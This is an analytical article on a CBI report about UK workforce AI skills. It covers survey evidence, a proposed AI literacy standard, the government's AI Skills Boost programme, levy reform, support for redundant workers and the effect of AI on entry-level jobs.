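The CBI reports that only 21% of workers feel confident using AI tools at work, and that 84% have had no AI training in the past year. It mentions only in a note that the evidence dates from 2024. According to *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,189 adults, 591 of them in work, between 29 February and 7 March 2024. The figures were almost two and a half years old when the CBI used them. The government published them only in January 2026, so newspapers have also treated them as current.

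The 21% does not mean that everyone else felt lost. Another 49% were neither confident nor unconfident, and 25% were unconfident.

Newer surveys use different questions, but they suggest that use has grown faster than training. The ONS found that by June 2026 over half of employed people used AI for work or education, but few firms had trained most of their staff. FE News' *The UK's AI ambitions outpacing its workforce readiness* reports that British enrolments in AI courses on Coursera, an online learning company, rose 55% in a year. This was slower than in 50 of the 98 countries Coursera compared, though the figures cover only its own customers.

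The Ipsos survey still shows what people wanted to learn. Over half of workers chose understanding AI's risks, protecting information and judging accuracy as important skills. In daily life, 40% felt confident about communicating with AI, but only 15% about keeping their information private while using it. A course that mostly taught people how to write prompts would focus on what they already found easiest.

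### What a national standard would add

The CBI wants DCMS to develop a national AI Literacy Standard with the British Standards Institution, the Department for Education, employers, training providers and Skills England, the government's skills agency. The standard would define the knowledge, skills and behaviour people need to use AI safely and effectively. Learners could earn small credentials one at a time, including one for board members.

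The idea first appeared in the CBI's *AI Skills Report*, which is dated November 2025, although the CBI now dates it to 2026 in citations. That version gave the work to DSIT, which still existed then, and aimed for publication by 2027. It proposed starting with quick guidance to test demand and considering a formal British or international standard later.

Courses run by employers, technology companies and professional bodies would count towards the standard if they passed a quality check. For example, the engineering firm might spend a morning teaching its inspectors when to distrust the camera. If the course qualified, an inspector could show the credential to her next employer, who would otherwise not know what the course had covered. The CBI does not say who would check the courses, who would test the learners or what either would cost. A firm with six inspectors might decide that getting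 its course approved was not worth the paperwork.

Skills England already has a benchmark for basic AI skills. Its chair says in *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) that the benchmark covers the skills needed to use simple AI tools confidently and responsibly at work. The agency has used it to check short courses from companies such as Google and Microsoft for a government programme. The CBI's standard would also cover more technical skills and board decisions, and would give employers a way to have their own courses recognised.

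This probably does not require a new standard. The CBI lists six existing frameworks, including Skills England's benchmark and one from Pearson, which sells courses and sat on the CBI's taskforce. The government is also updating its Essential Digital Skills Framework, according to techUK's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan*. Adding higher levels to the Skills England benchmark would probably be quicker than creating a new standard, and would spare employers from working out how a seventh framework relates to the existing six.

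### Ten million workers by 2030

The government's AI Skills Boost programme uses the benchmark. Ministers launched the programme in June 2025 with a target of 7.5 million workers by 2030, and raised the target to 10 million in January 2026. The new target is nearly a third of the workforce and includes at least 2 million workers from small and mid-sized organisations. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country* lists the CBI among the programme's partners.

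A participant creates an account on the AI Skills Hub website, fills in a learning profile and chooses a course. Mata's *How to learn AI for free as government invests £27m in training* reports that the January launch included 14 courses, lasting from 20 minutes to several hours. Anyone who completes one of the selected courses gets a virtual "AI foundations" badge.

The £27 million in that headline is for local technology jobs, professional courses and graduate traineeships. The Hub's own contract is worth £4 million, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies deliver their courses at no cost to the government, according to another answer there.

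The published numbers for the Hub and for courses measure different things. The numbers for the Hub's early months come from PwC UK, which designed it. The later ones come from ministers' answers, including one in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The total for courses comes from DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026).

| Period or date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub's first seven months | Registered users | More than 2,000 |
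| June 2025 to January 2026 | Courses completed with all partners | 1,001,147 |
| 19 March 2026 | Registered learners on the Hub | 55,952 |
| 24 April 2026 | Registered learners on the Hub | 65,965 |

The million is the number of courses completed, and one person can complete several. The total includes advanced data science courses and training that companies such as Microsoft and Barclays gave their own staff, some of which would have happened anyway. DSIT would not break the total down by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

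Partners completed about 143,000 courses a month over that period. At that rate, the total would reach about 9.4 million courses by the end of 2030, which looks close to the target. But if the average participant took two courses, the programme would have reached only 4.7 million people.

A similar scheme failed during the pandemic. In *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, Patel (2026) recalls that the Department for Education's "skills toolkits" website counted some visits as registrations, and some three-minute views as completed courses. The department eventually stopped publishing the figures. Patel also found that about 60% of the more than 590 courses listed on the new Hub charged a fee, though nearly all those from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were free. Sue Pember of HOLEX, an adult education network, warned that the Hub could become a marketing tool for expensive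 courses.

Others doubt that short courses teach the right things. Geo News' *UK aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030* reports that Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, said workers also need help to develop judgement, critical thinking and leadership. A 20-minute course could still be useful to a shopkeeper who has never tried AI and cannot picture a use for it, but an inspector has to learn on the production line when to overrule a camera. The CBI similarly tells firms to train people during their normal work.

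Some people need help with basics, such as creating an account, before an online AI course will be of much use to them. The CBI cites Lloyds research in which 17% of adults in the labour force lacked essential digital skills for work.

### Who would gain from changing the levy?

The CBI wants firms to pay for more of the longer training from the Growth and Skills Levy, formerly the Apprenticeship Levy. Employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million pay 0.5% of the excess, and can spend their contributions on approved training, mainly apprenticeships. A retailer with a pay bill of £10 million would pay £35,000 a year. But an apprenticeship doesn't suit a supervisor who needs two days' training on checking automatic refunds, so the CBI wants the levy to cover a wider range of short, accredited courses.

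The government has begun to allow this. In June it promoted new short apprenticeship units and an apprenticeship in AI and automation, both described in *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*. FE News' *Instep addresses the UK skills gap* reports that a training company will start a levy-funded AI course for leaders in February 2027.

Large employers and the companies that sell short courses would gain most from further reform. The engineering firm would gain nothing directly. If its 40 employees earn an average of £35,000, its pay bill is £1.4 million, so it pays no levy. It could lose, because apprenticeships at small firms draw on the same budget, which has more left for them when large employers don't spend all their contributions.

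The CBI acknowledges this problem and asks for lasting support for firms that do not pay the levy, but does not say how much. One possible source of money is in its earlier skills report, where it proposed that the Treasury spend on training everything raised by the levy and by the Immigration Skills Charge, which employers pay when they sponsor workers from abroad. The Treasury would then have to find other money for anything else those funds now support. Large firms can also share their levy funds. The CBI mentions a telecoms company that opened its funds to smaller firms and put 1,000 of its own people through AI apprenticeships in six months.

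Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, covers a September report that proposes another option, a Skills Tax Credit for employers. The credit could help firms too small to pay the levy, but it would also subsidise training that many firms would have bought anyway.

### Who pays for workers who move on?

The CBI sees only a limited case, mostly at small firms, for subsidising training for people already in work, because employers will pay for the skills they need. It worries more about people whom no employer has a reason to train.

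Suppose the online retailer redesigns its refund process and needs 40 clerks instead of 60. It will gladly train the 40 it keeps to handle difficult complaints. Retraining the other 20 as computer technicians might cost £4,000 each, or £80,000 in total, and their next employers would get the benefit. Employers have just as little reason to train a school-leaver they have not hired, or a 63-year-old who may retire before the training pays off.

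The CBI rates British support for late-career workers and retirees as "weak", the lowest rating it gives any group. One taskforce member described a 53-year-old network engineer who became an excellent customer service agent because he understood the technology and could sympathise with senior buyers. His employer happened to have a suitable vacancy, but many redundant workers have to look elsewhere.

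The CBI compares the danger with the decline of heavy industry in the 1980s and 1990s, which did lasting damage in places where workers could not move into growing industries. It wants support in place before large numbers of people need it, and calls this a shared role for government and industry. But its recommendation on helping people change employer is directed at government. The retailer would save 20 salaries, so ministers could reasonably ask it to contribute.

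### Lessons from Sweden, Austria and Singapore

Employers contribute in two of the three countries the CBI holds up as models. In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run job security councils, which employers fund under collective agreements. An adviser meets workers before their redundancy takes effect and helps them look for jobs or choose training. In 2013 the OECD reported that more than 80% of Swedish workers who lost their jobs were back in work within a year, one of the highest rates it found. That figure includes workers who got no help from a council and also reflects Sweden's strong labour market, so it does not measure the councils' effect.

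Austria's labour foundations serve a single company, a region or an industry, and move people from shrinking sectors to those short of workers. A well-known early example helped steelworkers in the late 1980s. Their former employer, the unemployment insurance fund and the workers who kept their jobs all paid towards it. Some participants trained for a new occupation. The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that participants had better job prospects and considerably higher wages than they would otherwise have had, and the wage gains lasted for at least five years. This is better evidence than a re-employment rate, but it comes from one industry almost 40 years ago.

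Singapore's SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme trains mid-career people before they have a new job. Government agencies approve the training providers and use vacancy data to decide which courses to offer. Universities, polytechnics and private companies teach the courses and help participants look for work. Some participants get an allowance while they study.

The CBI gives no costs or outcome figures for any of these schemes, so ministers cannot tell from its report which are worth copying. It also leaves out the role of Swedish unions, which Britain would find the hardest part to reproduce because most of its private-sector workers have no union to negotiate for them.

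A week after the CBI's launch, ministers announced a British trial resembling Singapore's programme. The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* describes the AI Career Launchpad, worth more than £400,000. It will offer six months of training with Barnsley College and paid placements with employers, and the government will then give the curriculum to other colleges. Under a second scheme, planned for September, Jobcentres would refer people for help using AI in applications and interview practice. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) reports that four more Barnsley projects received a total of over £800,000 in November for AI training in ordinary workplaces. If officials publish how many participants are still in work a year later, other towns will have better evidence than the CBI offers.

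### Will AI take the first jobs?

How much of this help Britain needs depends on how many jobs AI replaces. The CBI expects that AI will at first mainly help people do their existing jobs faster and more accurately. But it warns that some entry-level and routine work is already shrinking, and that AI agents could speed up the decline by taking over larger groups of tasks.

The report's most specific concern is entry-level work. Some firms expect their staffing to change from a pyramid, with many junior staff at the bottom, to a diamond, with most people in the middle. A contributor to the CBI's skills report said AI would remove "the tasks that teach you how to do your jobs". For example, a trainee accountant who never reconciles accounts may not notice when an AI system gets them wrong.

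The damage would take years to appear. Imagine an accountancy firm that hires 20 trainees a year, a quarter of whom become managers after eight years. If it cuts its intake to eight, it saves 12 salaries immediately, but eight years later it has two new managers a year instead of five. It may plan to recruit the other three from competitors, but that works only if the competitors have kept training.

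The CBI wants firms to redesign junior jobs. Some firms already pair new staff with mentors who review AI output with them, or give apprentices supervised responsibility for monitoring a system. Mentoring and supervision take up senior staff's time, which reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

British evidence on junior hiring is worrying but does not show that AI is the cause. techUK reports that the share of advertised cyber security jobs open to people with under a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 16% in 2025. Cyber security is a small field, and firms also hire fewer beginners when business is slow or employment costs rise. Across the economy, nearly 1 million people aged 16 to 24 are not in work, education or training, according to FE News' *£100m for Apprenticeships is a Start*. Six in ten of them have never had a job, a problem that existed long before ChatGPT.

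The effect on total employment still looks small, since few firms have told the ONS that AI led them to cut staff. But if a firm replaces a departing junior with someone more experienced, its headcount stays the same and young jobseekers have one fewer vacancy to apply for.

Economists disagree about how much time Britain has to adapt. Simon Johnson thinks it has some time if it starts now, but has warned that AI threatens "jobs with dignity". The CBI's skills report cites a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs worldwide could disappear by 2030 while 170 million new ones appear. Even if that is right, a clerk made redundant in Leeds may lack the skills for the new jobs or live too far from them.

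Unions and employers argue over regulation, but they share some ground on AI training. The CBI's skills report cites a TUC paper in support of AI training for all workers, and proposes a National AI Skills Delivery Board that would include unions. The CBI's August proposal for a delivery group does not include a seat for unions. The TUC also wants workers to have a say before an employer introduces AI, because retraining comes too late to change a decision about which jobs to cut.

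Ministers have responded mainly with job targets for young people. The October jobs plan for digital industries sets a target of 20,000 entry-level jobs a year. Professional services firms have promised to recruit 22,400 apprentices under 25 each year for five years, according to *Over 100,000 job and training opportunities a year* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). The apprenticeship pledge is particularly valuable because it covers accountancy and law, where AI can do much of the routine work. The government should check how many of these apprentices the firms would have hired anyway.

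### Does training raise the returns from AI?

The CBI says businesses consistently identify their workers' abilities as what separates successful AI projects from stalled pilots. In a Chartered Management Institute poll, covered in City AM's *Untrained managers are stalling Britain’s AI returns*, two in five managers said they lacked the training to make AI work. These are opinions about what is missing, and do not measure how much a course would help.

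DSIT has estimated the value of the AI Skills Boost by assuming a benefit, not measuring one. If training raised each worker's output by 1%, or about £770 a year, 10 million workers would add over £7.5 billion. DSIT calls the figure "highly uncertain". For someone who works 1,700 hours a year, a 1% gain equals 17 hours of extra work. That is plausible for a good course that changes how someone does their job, but optimistic for one that lasts 20 minutes.

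It also cites research by the International Monetary Fund, which found that AI skills in Britain are associated with pay about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. Part of this gap may exist because workers with such skills are more able or ambitious in other ways, or because the firms that want them pay everyone more. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a beginner's pay would rise after earning a badge.

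The CBI's skills report gives a more detailed example from the University of Manchester, where staff can take a 13-month apprenticeship in data and AI. They spend about six hours a week, or roughly 340 hours in all, learning and applying new tools. Some report saving up to four hours a week. At that rate, an employee would need about 85 weeks to save as many hours as the apprenticeship took, though some of the 340 hours go on useful work. An employee who saves only one hour a week would need more than six years, and the tools will have changed by then.
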